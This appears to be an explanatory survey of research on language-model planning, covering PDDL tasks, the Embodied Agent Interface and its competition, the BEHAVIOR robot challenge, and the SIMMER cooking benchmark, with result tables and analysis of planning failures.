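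The proof is about information, but language models are also sensitive to wording. In the server task, the description for planning ahead states that all three buckets must be on server 1. The overview for acting agents describes the goal as traffic "consolidated onto one server if possible". The goals are equivalent because server 2 must end up off, but a model may find the first version easier to follow.

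### Results for nine methods

Each domain has eight solvable tasks and two impossible ones, for 50 tasks in all. The shortest plans have between 2 and 63 actions. Four models attempted every task once with each of six prompting strategies and once with each of three agent designs, for 1,800 episodes. The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved.

| Method | How it works | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
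|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning ahead** | | | | | |
| Direct | Write the plan | 57.5 | 12.5 | 45.0 | 25.0 |
| Chain-of-thought | Reason freely, then write the plan | 77.5 | 27.5 | 62.5 | 22.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | List subgoals first | 75.0 | 17.5 | 65.0 | 22.5 |
| Step-Back | List constraints first | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 |
| Self-Refine | Write a draft, check names and format, revise | 57.5 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 22.5 |
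| Tree of Thoughts | Extend several partial plans and keep the two with the best scores | 42.5 | 17.5 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| **Acting** | | | | | |
| ReAct | Reason, make one call, read the result, repeat | 40.0 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| Reflexion | ReAct with written lessons from errors | 35.0 | 7.5 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| Critic | ReAct with a review of each proposed action | 35.0 | 0.0 | 32.5 | 10.0 |

The best result for planning ahead was 77.5% (31 of 40 tasks), and the best for acting was 40% (16 tasks). All four models did worse with ReAct than with the simplest form of planning ahead. Averaged over models and methods, success fell in every domain, most sharply in Blocksworld (from 30% to 7%) and least in Gripper (from 46% to 38%).

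The differences between prompting strategies are less certain. With only 40 tasks and so many comparisons, a gain over direct prompting had to be at least 25 percentage points to be statistically reliable, and none was that large. Chain-of-thought's 20-point gain for GPT-4o may still be real. The choice of model mattered more. Averaged over the six strategies, success rates ranged from 17% for the weakest model to 61% for the strongest.

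Inapplicable actions caused most of the failures, appearing in 89% of the failed plans written in advance. Plans that obeyed every rule but missed the goal were much rarer. Of the plans that succeeded, 83% were as short as possible.

### Acting without looking

The prompt warned agents that a single invalid move would end the episode and advised them to query the state when unsure, but only 7.3% of their actions followed a fresh query. In 58% of episodes with at least one action, the agent never queried the state. Precondition violations ended about two-thirds of the episodes on solvable tasks.

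Still, an agent doesn't need to check the state before every action. Nothing in these tasks happens by chance, so an agent that tracks the state correctly can predict the result of each step. GPT-4o with ReAct solved the server task in eight calls. It read the overview, the rules and the state once at the start, then carried out the four actions and claimed success.

Models that plan ahead never check the state after reading the description, yet they did better than the agents. So the agents' few state queries explain why they gained so little from being able to check, but not why they did worse. The researchers suggest that agents commit to actions before they have a complete plan, which is plausible, particularly because the prompt told them to propose one action at a time. Telling an agent to write out the full plan before its first action would test this directly, but none of the three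 designs did so.

### Why reflection and a critic did not help

Reflexion and the critic are meant to help an agent correct itself. Neither beat plain ReAct for any of the four models, and both lacked the information they most needed.

The original Reflexion lets an agent write down what went wrong after a failed attempt and then retry the whole task. Here a precondition violation ended the episode, so the agent got no second attempt. It wrote lessons only after badly formed calls, such as one naming a bucket that didn't exist. It could learn from these lessons how to phrase an action, but not whether the action was applicable.

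The critic was a second call to the same model, which approved or rejected each proposed action. It received the same history as the agent and could not query the state, so if the agent had lost track of which server a bucket was on, the critic had no better record to check. Precondition violations ended 66% of episodes with the critic on solvable tasks, compared with 67% for ReAct. Each rejection also used up a call, and 15% of episodes with the critic ran out of budget, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

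A plan checker can supply what this critic lacked. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a sample message to the model reports that step 4 of its plan, stacking block b on block c, is invalid because c is not clear, which gives the model a specific fault to correct. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) gives agents a similar tool, which names the first invalid action in a proposed plan and explains the problem without changing the state.

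Critics may also be more useful for complete plans than for single actions. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on tasks that involve choosing and using software tools. With a critic that had a list of common error types, InternVL3.5-241B's share of correct complete plans rose from 22% to 60%, while its share of correct next actions in tasks already under way rose only from 79% to 81%. A language model graded the answers using the same error types, which may have inflated the gains. But scores also rose on ToolSandbox, a test that carries out the plans, by 3.4 to 5.5 points for three models whose plans were revised after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro.

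The Barcelona researchers used their Self-Refine strategy to review whole plans, but only for wrong names, wrong arguments and formatting errors. They left out preconditions because earlier work had found language models unreliable at judging them.

### Tasks that have no solution

The researchers created the ten impossible tasks by making small changes to solvable ones. In Logistics, for example, they removed the only truck in the destination city, and in Blocksworld they asked for a tower in which the blocks form a circle.

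Models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9%. They gave up on a solvable task once in 1,440 episodes. The best combinations of model and method recognised four of the ten impossible tasks.

Of the 22 correct answers given in advance, 13 came from one Gripper task, in which the robot starts with neither gripper free and neither holding a ball, so it can never pick anything up. In the Logistics task, by contrast, a package can travel most of the way before the missing truck stops it. A model can solve a task by finding one plan that works, but to show that a task is impossible, it has to rule out each plan or find a reason why none can work.

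Parts of the test may have discouraged models from answering "impossible". The prompt for planning ahead told them to "make the safest progress" if they were unsure, which favours writing a plan. In the acting episodes, about nine in ten misses ended with a precondition violation, so the agent could not discover the obstacle later.

Sun and colleagues also included impossible tasks and tested newer models. The table gives the percentage of the impossible tasks that each model correctly refused.

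| Model | Contradictory demands | Missing information | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 39 | 30 |

Newer models don't fully explain why these rates are far above 8.9%. GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, refused 78% of the tasks with contradictory demands but recognised at most four of the ten impossible PDDL tasks with any method. A contradiction in the instructions is easier to notice than an obstacle that follows only from the rules for each action. The high rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro therefore don't show that these models would recognise an impossible delivery or an impossible tower.

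### Older models, chosen on purpose

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* uses four models, none of which is a reasoning model, and its version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024. The researchers chose these models because the prompting strategies and agent designs were invented with such models in mind. Reasoning models already do some of what the strategies are meant to add. The results are evidence about the methods with older models, not about the limits of current ones, and reasoning models have since solved far larger tasks from PDDL descriptions.

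Each model attempted each task only once with each method. The 95% confidence intervals for the best results are wide, at 65–90% for planning ahead and 25–55% for acting.

Sun and colleagues' results for newer models leave open whether the gap between planning ahead and acting persists. GPT-5 correctly answered 77% of the step-by-step tasks and 75% of the whole-plan tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 77% and 64%. In the step-by-step tasks, however, the model receives a record of earlier actions and chooses only the next one to three, so its own mistakes cannot accumulate over a long series of actions.

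### An agent with a simulator

In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 Blocksworld tasks, using a simulator they built that showed the model the new state after every action. The simulator could also list all the applicable actions, and the model could return to the start at any time. A failed action did not end the attempt, so the model might be expected to do much better than an agent that fails at its first mistake.

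For comparison, the same model wrote whole plans in advance. If a plan was invalid, the model started over without feedback on what was wrong. Both methods had 180 seconds per task.

| Method | Tasks solved, of 102 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plans, with repeated attempts | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| One action at a time in the simulator | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| The planner LAMA | 87 (85.3%) | – |

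With one run per task, a difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance. The simulator did not produce a large improvement, though it used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task. The comparison was demanding because the model often had several chances to write a valid plan, and it typically made 15 attempts on tasks it failed.

In this setting, the model could have avoided every precondition violation by choosing from the list of applicable actions, but it still had to decide which of them led towards the goal. Göbel and colleagues argue that this is why the simulator helped so little. When a programming agent's code fails a test, the error message often points to the fault, whereas the simulator confirmed that an action had worked but not that it was useful. The researchers propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after each action, which would test their explanation.

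The time limit may also have contributed. The model took about two minutes to find one valid plan of 186 actions in the simulator. Longer plans might not have fit within the three-minute limit, and 28 of its attempts ran out of time.

In six other tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped early because it judged them impossible. It was wrong about at least four, which it solved when writing whole plans. The models in the Barcelona study almost never made this mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 could explore and start over, so it had more opportunity to get stuck and conclude that the task was impossible.

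### Choosing the action that looks best now

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how step-by-step choice can fail. It describes a language-model agent as following a greedy policy. In state s, the agent scores each available action a by how good it looks at that moment, written û(s, a), and takes the one with the highest score.

There is no limit to how much reward an agent can miss by greedily choosing the action with the highest score. Suppose action a scores higher than action b, but a leads to a state where no reward is available. Action b brings no immediate reward either, but the next step after it brings a reward of M, which can be any positive number. The greedy agent chooses a and gets nothing.

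Keeping several partial plans does not remove the problem. Suppose an agent keeps the B plans with the highest total scores. If B + 1 useless first actions each score 1 and the only good one scores 0, the agent drops the good one immediately. An agent that looks one step further before choosing would see the reward M and choose correctly.

Looking further ahead has limits too. An agent that adds up the rewards over the next k steps does not count a reward at step k + 1. Wang and colleagues show that in a task of H steps, such an agent can miss ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ rewards of the maximum size, where the brackets mean rounding down. With k = 2 and H = 61, that is 20 rewards.

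These proofs describe the worst case, in tasks designed to make a particular score misleading. If the score reflected the long-term value of each action, the greedy agent would make perfect choices. It is also an assumption that language models choose greedily. A model that writes out the consequences of several actions before choosing one is looking ahead, even if it carries out only one step.

The experiments give the idea some support. In most of them, an agent answers a question by following links through a network of facts. The researchers included traps, which are first steps that look promising but lead away from the answer.

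| Method | Fell into the trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Keeping several partial plans | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE, the researchers' own method | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE simulates several possible futures, has a language model compare them, takes one action and then repeats the process. All the methods performed equally well when the researchers forced them to take the correct first step, and all failed when forced into the trap. The first choice therefore accounted for most of the difference in performance on these tasks.

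They also tested FLARE on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. ReAct completed 61.3% of the tasks on its own and 77.8% with FLARE. However, a model trained on such tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) reached 77.4% without an explicit search. Training can apparently provide much of the benefit of lookahead.

The Tree of Thoughts strategy in the Barcelona study resembles the method that keeps several partial plans. The model scored short continuations from 0 to 10, added up the scores and kept the two best partial plans. This strategy used about 22 times as many tokens as direct prompting and lowered success for three of the four models, possibly because the scores did not predict well what came later.

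But greedy choice cannot explain the most common failure in that study. Wang and colleagues' agents choose only among actions available in the current state, so they cannot violate a precondition. An agent that tries to switch off a server still carrying traffic is wrong about the current state or has ignored a rule. The Barcelona researchers recommend a validator that blocks such actions before they take effect, but they leave open whether the agents would then find a way to the goal.

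## Four planning abilities tested separately

In the Barcelona study, agents could look up the goal and the rules for every action. A household robot is more likely to receive an instruction such as "clean the refrigerator". It has to work out which facts must be true for the instruction to be fulfilled, which steps lead there and what each step requires. If it fails, a success rate alone doesn't show where it went wrong. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests four abilities separately. In each test, the language model does one job, and existing data or tools do the rest.

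The test uses two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The model receives a list of objects and facts rather than a view of either simulator, and it answers in text. The VirtualHome part has 338 instructions, with reference plans averaging 8.8 actions, and the BEHAVIOR part has 100 tasks, with plans averaging 14.6. BEHAVIOR had no symbolic actions, so Li and colleagues wrote a simulator with 30 of them.

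### Cleaning a refrigerator in four parts

One BEHAVIOR task is to clean some trays, a bowl and a refrigerator with a rag and then leave the rag next to the sink. The table uses the refrigerator as the example for all four abilities. Numbers such as the 97 in fridge.97 distinguish objects of the same kind.

| Ability | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Starting state, instruction in English | Goal facts, such as not stained(fridge.97) and next_to(rag.0, sink.82) |
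| Subgoal decomposition | Starting state, formal goal | States to pass through: rag next to the sink, tap on, rag soaked, tap off, fridge open, fridge not stained |
| Action sequencing | Starting state, formal goal, action model | Grasp the rag, place it next to the sink, turn on the tap, soak the rag, turn off the tap, open the fridge, clean the fridge |
| Transition modelling | Starting state, formal goal, names and parameters of the actions | For soak(x): preconditions holding(x), next_to(sink, agent) and toggled_on(sink); effect soaked(x) |

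Goals and subgoals are formulas in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on a whole sequence of states. The test uses only a small part of it, and the most important word in that part is "then". For a run t,

"A then B" is true if A holds at some step and B holds at a later step.

For example, "soaked(rag.0) then not stained(fridge.97)" is true of any run in which the rag is wet at some point and the fridge is clean later. The formula doesn't specify how the robot reaches these states, so the checker can accept different plans for the same goal.

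The published example contains a mistake. The robot puts the rag down in the second step, but the rule for soaking requires the robot to be holding it, so the fourth step violates a precondition.

### Scoring the answers

For goal interpretation, a program compares the model's goal facts with a list by human annotators. Precision P is the share of the model's facts that are on the annotators' list, and recall R is the share of the annotators' facts that the model found. The score combines them:

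F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

If the annotators list four facts and the model lists six, three of which are correct, then precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and F₁ is 0.6.

For action sequencing, the simulator runs the plan to check whether it is valid. A goal can often be met in several ways. If the task is to put one apple in each of two jars, either apple can go in either jar. A BEHAVIOR task has more than 4,100 such alternatives on average.

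A list of subgoals doesn't specify the actions needed to reach them, so a search program looks for actions that lead from each subgoal to the next. The simulator then scores the resulting plan in the same way. If several action sequences fit the subgoals, the score comes from the best one.

Model-written rules receive two scores. The first is an F₁ score that measures how closely their preconditions and effects match those written by human experts. The second measures whether a classical planner can use the rules to find any plan for the task, even one that would fail in the simulator.

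### Naming the error in a plan

Some answers fail before they run because the program cannot read them, an object or action doesn't exist, or an action has the wrong number of objects. If the simulator rejects an action for another reason, the checker goes through four questions and stops at the first that applies:

1. Is the object unsuitable for the action, as when the robot tries to open a shelf? This is an affordance error.
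2. Is the intended effect already true, as when the robot switches on a light that is on? This is an additional step.
3. Does the action have an unmet precondition that has never been true during the run? This is a missing step.
4. Was the unmet precondition true earlier? This is a wrong order.

In the kitchen example, reaching for the apple without opening the fridge counts as a missing-step error, because open(fridge) has never been true. Reaching for it with the bowl in the gripper counts as a wrong-order error, because the gripper was free earlier. The wrong-order label is only partly helpful, since putting the bowl back down would fix the error by adding a step instead of changing the order.

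### Results in 2024

Li and colleagues tested 18 models. The scores of GPT-4o and o1-preview, which was a new reasoning model at the time, show the range among the stronger models. All figures are percentages.

| Ability | GPT-4o, VirtualHome | o1-preview, VirtualHome | GPT-4o, BEHAVIOR | o1-preview, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation, F₁ | 36.5 | 42.7 | 79.2 | 81.6 |
| Subgoal decomposition, tasks completed | 88.8 | 89.4 | 49.0 | 57.0 |
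| Action sequencing, tasks completed | 71.5 | 65.2 | 47.0 | 81.0 |
| Transition modelling, F₁ | 46.7 | 48.0 | 60.9 | 69.5 |
| Transition modelling, planner finds a plan | 68.2 | 72.4 | 67.0 | 89.0 |

The largest difference is in ordering actions on BEHAVIOR, where GPT-4o completed 47% of tasks and o1-preview 81%. Most of GPT-4o's failures came from missing steps, which affected 36% of its plans but only 6% of o1-preview's. When GPT-4o received feedback on its errors and could plan again, it completed 59% of the tasks. Both models are now old, so these figures don't measure the limits of current models.

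On VirtualHome, o1-preview ordered actions less successfully than GPT-4o. Error counts from Li and colleagues point to invalid output as a simpler explanation than their own suggestion that some models overthink short tasks and act on irrelevant objects. About 18% of o1-preview's plans had unreadable output or non-existent names, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. Its plans also had fewer missing steps than GPT-4o's, so its planning may have been no worse.

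On BEHAVIOR, o1-preview found splitting a goal into subgoals harder than writing the full plan, even though a search program fills in the actions. Steps were missing from 25% of its subgoal lists, and the search could add only a limited number of actions per subgoal, so it could not fill in every missing step. Models often left out the step of opening a container before taking something out of it, even when the prompt included a reminder.

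Testing the abilities separately also hides how errors combine. GPT-4o's success on BEHAVIOR fell from 48% to 38% when it had to split its own interpretation of the goal, rather than the correct goal, into subgoals.

### Relations and single objects

A state goal concerns one object, such as a fridge that should not be stained, while a relation goal links two, such as a tray that should be inside the fridge. Li and colleagues conclude that relations are generally harder. The difference is clearest when models write rules. On BEHAVIOR, o1-preview scored 78.3% on preconditions and effects involving object states but 56.3% on those involving spatial relations. On VirtualHome, it scored 58.5% and 38.8%.

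One reason may be that moving either of two objects can undo the relation between them. In one BEHAVIOR task, three sheets of plywood should end up next to each other. A model's subgoals put sheet 78 next to sheet 79 and then moved sheet 79 next to sheet 80, which separated it from sheet 78.

The results for complete plans are less uniform. When the models ordered actions, 16 of the 18 met state goals more often than relation goals on VirtualHome, but 15 of the 18 did the opposite on BEHAVIOR. The BEHAVIOR figures are hard to interpret because many goal conditions there apply to a whole group of objects, such as every tray, and the entire condition fails if one tray is dirty or in the wrong place.

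### Chicken on the table

For the task "serve a meal", GPT-4o and many other models wrote the goal ontop(chicken, table). The annotators' goal was to have the chicken on a plate and the plate on the table. People say "put the chicken on the table" and expect the listener to think of the plate, but a robot following the models' goal would put the chicken directly on the table. For "cleaning sneakers", the models left out the requirement that the shoes end up on the floor.

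Models also included facts that didn't belong in the goal. For a task about having a drink, GPT-4o listed open(freezer) as a goal, although opening the freezer is only an intermediate step. On VirtualHome, GPT-4o found 59% of the annotators' goal facts, but only 26% of the facts it listed matched theirs. Extra goal facts can lead to bad plans, because a planner that has to satisfy open(freezer) will leave the freezer open.

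Some of these mismatches may result from the annotators' choices. A short instruction rarely specifies every fact about the final state, and a model cannot always predict which facts the annotators chose to record. The score doesn't distinguish a failure of common sense from a reasonable answer that differs from the reference.

### When a planner succeeds on wrong rules

Suppose a model writes the kitchen's rules but leaves out that the robot needs a free gripper to open a door. A planner using these rules might return a plan in which the robot takes the apple out of the fridge and then opens the microwave. The plan is valid under the model's rules, but it fails in the kitchen because the robot is holding the apple.

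Leaving out a precondition can only make more actions applicable, which loosens the constraints on the planner's search for a valid plan. If a model wrote suitable effects but no preconditions, the planner could use any action at any time and would easily find plans, many of them useless.

One of the 2024 results fits this pattern. On VirtualHome, the planner found plans for 91.9% of tasks when it used rules written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best result among the 18 models. But those rules scored only 34.1% against the experts' version, and 13 other models scored higher. Li and colleagues found that models tended to leave object states out of preconditions and list too many of them as effects, both of which make planning easier. With spatial relations, models tended to do the reverse.

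Partly correct rules can also cause a planner to fail. In one VirtualHome task, the planner found no plan when it combined GPT-4o's rule for plugging in a device with the experts' rules for walking to it and switching it on. A set of rules has to use its predicates consistently, so replacing one rule with a better one can break a working plan.

A planner's success is therefore weak evidence that the rules are correct unless someone also runs the plan. Even then, a robot can correct its rules from experience only if it can detect that an action has failed.

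### The 2025 competition

The test's developers turned it into a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58 teams took part. The final evaluation used hidden tasks with 4,745 instructions, including six new scenarios. The table gives each team's average over the four abilities, in percent.

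| Team | Result | Main method | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxisTilted2 | First | Train small models on checked answers | 81.7 | 98.5 |
| SingaX | Second | Add rules learned from errors to the prompt | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| CtrlAct | Third | Clarify wording and choose among many answers | 72.4 | 90.4 |
| nju-lamda12 | Most innovative | Simulate the plan, reflect on errors and retry | 76.4 | 86.3 |
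| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Baseline | Answer directly | 61.2 | 73.4 |

AxisTilted2 had a stronger model, such as GPT-5-mini, answer each practice task and sent the answer to the competition's checker. If the checker found an error, the model received the error log and tried again, up to eight times. The team then trained Qwen3 models on the corrected answers. On BEHAVIOR, a 0.6-billion-parameter model completed 98% of the action-sequencing tasks. VirtualHome required a 32-billion-parameter model and a second model that judged and improved its answers.

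Without training any models, SingaX gave the checker's error logs to GPT-5, which wrote general warnings, such as one to open a closed container before using it. Models from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families then answered with these warnings in their prompts, and another model chose the best answer.

CtrlAct raised its success rate in action sequencing from 79% to 85% by sampling many plans and choosing among them. Reinforcement learning made its models worse at putting steps in order. The agent by nju-lamda12 found an error through simulated execution, turned it into a rule and retried the task.

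Unlike the critic in the Barcelona study, AxisTilted2, SingaX and nju-lamda12 all had feedback from a program that contains the true rules. Bao and colleagues conclude that extra computation when answering is essential, because models are better at checking long plans than at writing them in one go. The winning team's results on BEHAVIOR don't fully support this, since a very small model performed nearly perfectly after training.

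That model had learned a particular simulator well, which is narrower than learning to plan in any home. The original test has rules for 33 actions in VirtualHome and 30 in BEHAVIOR, few enough for a trained model to learn them all. AxisTilted2's rules matched the experts' perfectly in both simulators. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, scored only 45.1% for its VirtualHome rules, although the planner found a plan using them in 91% of tasks.

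### The ability that stayed weakest

Goal interpretation on VirtualHome remained the weakest ability. AxisTilted2 had the best score, at 65.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.8%. On BEHAVIOR, AxisTilted2 reached 99.6%. Bao and colleagues name spatial relations as the main remaining obstacle, but they don't report relations separately in their final results.

The CtrlAct team found that many errors on VirtualHome goals came from ambiguous language, which may help explain why these goals are so hard. "Wash clothes", for instance, describes an activity, and whether the goal includes clean clothes depends on where the task ends. The team added rules for such cases to the prompt. A model can learn such conventions from examples, but they may not hold for other annotators, let alone for a person giving instructions at home.

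In 2026, the Embodied Agent Interface Challenge moved to CVPR, a computer-vision conference. It kept the four abilities and the original 438 tasks, and still described the scene to the model in symbols.

### The same kind of chores with a robot body

A separate competition, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, tests whether a simulated robot can physically carry out household tasks. The robot has a wheeled base, a jointed torso and two arms with grippers. It receives camera images, distance measurements and the positions of its joints, but no list of facts. It must move between rooms and open, pour, wipe or cook things in a simulator with realistic physics. The 2026 edition had 100 tasks, each with 200 demonstrations by people controlling the robot remotely.

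The competition still scores the result in symbols. As Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, explain, a run scores 1 if every goal fact holds. Otherwise its Q-score is

Q = goal facts that hold / all goal facts

A robot that achieves three of four goal facts gets a score, Q, of 0.75. If a goal can be met in several ways, the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* bases the score on the one that best matches the final state. The organisers average Q over several runs of each task, with different starting arrangements, and then over all tasks.

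Tasks with the same average Q can have very different completion rates. One system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) had an average Q of 0.700 both for cooking a frozen pie and for tidying a bathroom, but it completed the pie task in seven of ten runs and the bathroom task in only two. In the bathroom, it usually did much of the work without finishing.

The results for 2025 and 2026 show rapid progress.

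| Year and place | Tasks | Q | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025, second | 50 | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2026, second | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, ninth | 100 | 0.446 | 27.3% |

The ninth-placed team's figures come from public test cases, while the others come from hidden ones. The 2026 edition added 50 new tasks and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time, so the two years are not directly comparable. Larchenko and colleagues won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026. On the 50 tasks shared by both editions, which allow a closer comparison, their learned control model improved from 0.260 to 0.371.

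*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed system, which builds on Cosmos 3, a model trained to predict both future video and the robot's movements. The team added versions specialised for picking up, placing, opening and closing, as well as a separate model that estimates how far the task has progressed.

### What symbolic actions leave out

In the symbolic test, grasping a rag is one line of a plan. But a robot needs 23 numbers at each moment to command its base, torso, arms and grippers. The 2026 demonstrations contain 211 million video frames in 20,000 runs, or about 10,500 frames per run. The time budgets in the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) updates imply that the longest task allows about 39,000 control steps.

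In the simulators that Bao and colleagues used, a symbolic action always succeeds if its preconditions are met, but a physical grasp can miss, or the object can slip. The Robot Learning Collective, the 2025 winners, point out that the demonstrations show only successful runs, so a model trained on them sees few examples of how to recover.

Symbols also leave out the details that connect one action to the next. The fact holding(cup) is the same whether the robot grips the cup by the handle or the rim, but a poor grip may prevent it from placing the cup on a shelf. In experiments by Rui and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, completing one learned skill did not always leave the robot ready for the next. An action model for a physical robot would need preconditions about position and grip that household planning languages usually omit.

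Identifying the current state is another difficulty. A closed microwave may look the same before and after the robot puts food in it, although the next action should be different. For this reason, He and colleagues give their model images from the previous two seconds and an estimate of its progress. In the symbolic test, the model's input would state that the food is inside.

In 2025, a small trained model completed 98% of symbolic BEHAVIOR tasks, while the winning robot completed 12.4% of physical runs. The gap shows that putting actions in the correct order is only a small part of doing a chore, but it doesn't measure the difficulty of movement alone, because the tasks and systems differ.

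In the physical challenge, Larchenko and colleagues' learned model receives a code for one of 100 known tasks rather than an instruction. It was trained on 200 demonstrations of each task, so it doesn't have to interpret a new goal. A high Q-score therefore doesn't show the ability to plan an unfamiliar chore, which the symbolic test was designed to examine.

Language-model agents can restore that ability. Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra practise on training examples and then control the robot in 14 tasks, using tools for observing and moving. Its average Q was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned model. The team chose these tasks because the agent had done better on them in trials, so the gap would probably be smaller across all 100 tasks.

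He and colleagues also report results for a GPT-6 Astra agent by SenseNova, which used knowledge prepared from the demonstrations. It completed 37% of the 100 tasks with one run each, close to the second-place system's 41.2% with 20 runs per task. On average, the agent used more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes to prepare for and carry out each task.

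## Preconditions that instructions leave unstated

The missing-step errors in *Embodied Agent Interface* show up because a later action fails. In a kitchen, some missing steps don't cause a later action to fail. A cook can slice raw chicken and then chop lettuce on the same unwashed board, but the salad may make someone ill. Recipe writers rarely mention washing the board because they expect readers to know to do it.

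SIMMER (June 2026) tests language models for mistakes of this kind. The models write cooking plans, and a program runs them in a symbolic kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. SIMMER's developers took the actions and objects from recipes on the how-to websites wikiHow and Instructables. GPT-5.4 drafted most of the preconditions and effects, and the developers corrected them. The 100 recipes average 26.6 actions and 31.5 objects, so the plans are nearly twice as long as the BEHAVIOR plans in *Embodied Agent Interface*.

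### Running the plan, then auditing the kitchen

The program first goes through the plan step by step. If a step names an action or object that doesn't exist, the program records a failure and skips the step. Otherwise it checks the action's preconditions, records a failure for each one that doesn't hold, and updates the state. All of these are immediate failures. In the Barcelona study an immediate failure ends the run, but here the run continues, so one plan can have many.

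After the last step, the program checks every ingredient for contamination, dirt and undercooking, and checks whether any appliance is still on. A problem found here is a latent failure, a mistake that lets the plan continue but spoils the result or leaves a hazard. A latent failure is irreversible if no later action can repair the damage. The robot can still switch off a stove, but it cannot make contaminated lettuce safe to eat raw.

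The chicken and lettuce show how such a failure develops as the facts change.

| Step | Action | Facts that become true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the raw chicken on the board | contaminated(hands), contaminated(board) |
| 2 | Slice the chicken | contaminated(knife) |
| 3 | Fry the chicken | cooked(chicken) |
| 4 | Put the lettuce on the board | contaminated(lettuce) |
| 5 | Chop the lettuce and serve the meal | served(meal) |

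Every action is applicable when the robot reaches it. Step 4 does harm only because of step 1, since lettuce on a clean board would be fine. Planning researchers call this a conditional effect, meaning that an action makes a fact true only if some other fact already holds. Washing the hands, board and knife before step 4 would keep the lettuce safe. Washing the board after step 4 would not clean the lettuce. The robot could also prepare the salad first, which requires no extra washing.

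The published algorithm lists failures but doesn't compare the finished dish with the recipe. A plan therefore counts as error-free if it breaks no rule and leaves no hazard, even if the dish doesn't match the recipe.

### Results for six models

The developers ran the models in March 2026. The table gives the percentage of plans with at least one failure of each kind.

| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
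|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 45 |

GPT-5.4 had latent failures in almost twice as many plans as Claude Opus 4.6, but only about half of its latent failures were irreversible, compared with nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 ran at its low reasoning setting, and Llama and Qwen ran with reasoning switched off. Stronger models have appeared since, so the table doesn't show what current models can do.

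The most common cause of immediate failures was exceeding the robot's limit of one held object, for example by reaching for an egg while holding a bowl. Models also failed to track the state and tried to open a fridge that was already open or pour from an empty container. Less often, they tried to chop a liquid or use an object that didn't exist.

Contamination through contact was the most common latent failure. Models also skipped preparation steps that recipes leave unstated and kitchen tasks that remained once the food was ready. In one plan by GPT-5.4, the robot picked up raw bacon at step 14, touched the bread with unwashed hands at step 46, and left the stove on.

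### Feedback at each step

An agent that acts step by step could correct many of these mistakes if it received feedback about them from the kitchen. The developers tested GPT-5.4 with two methods that provide such feedback, ReAct and Inner Monologue.

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
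| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

ReAct almost eliminated immediate failures but produced slightly fewer error-free plans than writing the whole plan in advance. When the robot reaches for an egg with a bowl in its gripper, the program rejects the action, and the model can put the bowl down. But the program accepts putting lettuce on a contaminated board, so nothing prompts the model to correct the mistake.

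That explains why latent failures didn't fall, but not why they rose by almost 80%. The developers suggest that agents take extra actions when they replan, and that each one is another chance to spread contamination. This is plausible, since a robot that puts things down and picks them up again touches more surfaces. An agent may also treat a run of successful actions as evidence that nothing is wrong. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

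### Predicting the consequences of each action

The developers' remedy is a longer prompt, which they call counterfactual foresight. Before writing each step, the model has to work out where everything is and what the robot is holding, check the step's preconditions, predict its effects and look for hazards. If it finds a problem, it revises the step. At the end, it checks that everything is in a safe state. The model does all this by reasoning, without feedback from the kitchen.

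To see which part of the prompt helped, they tested GPT-5.4 with the state tracking and the safety checks separately.

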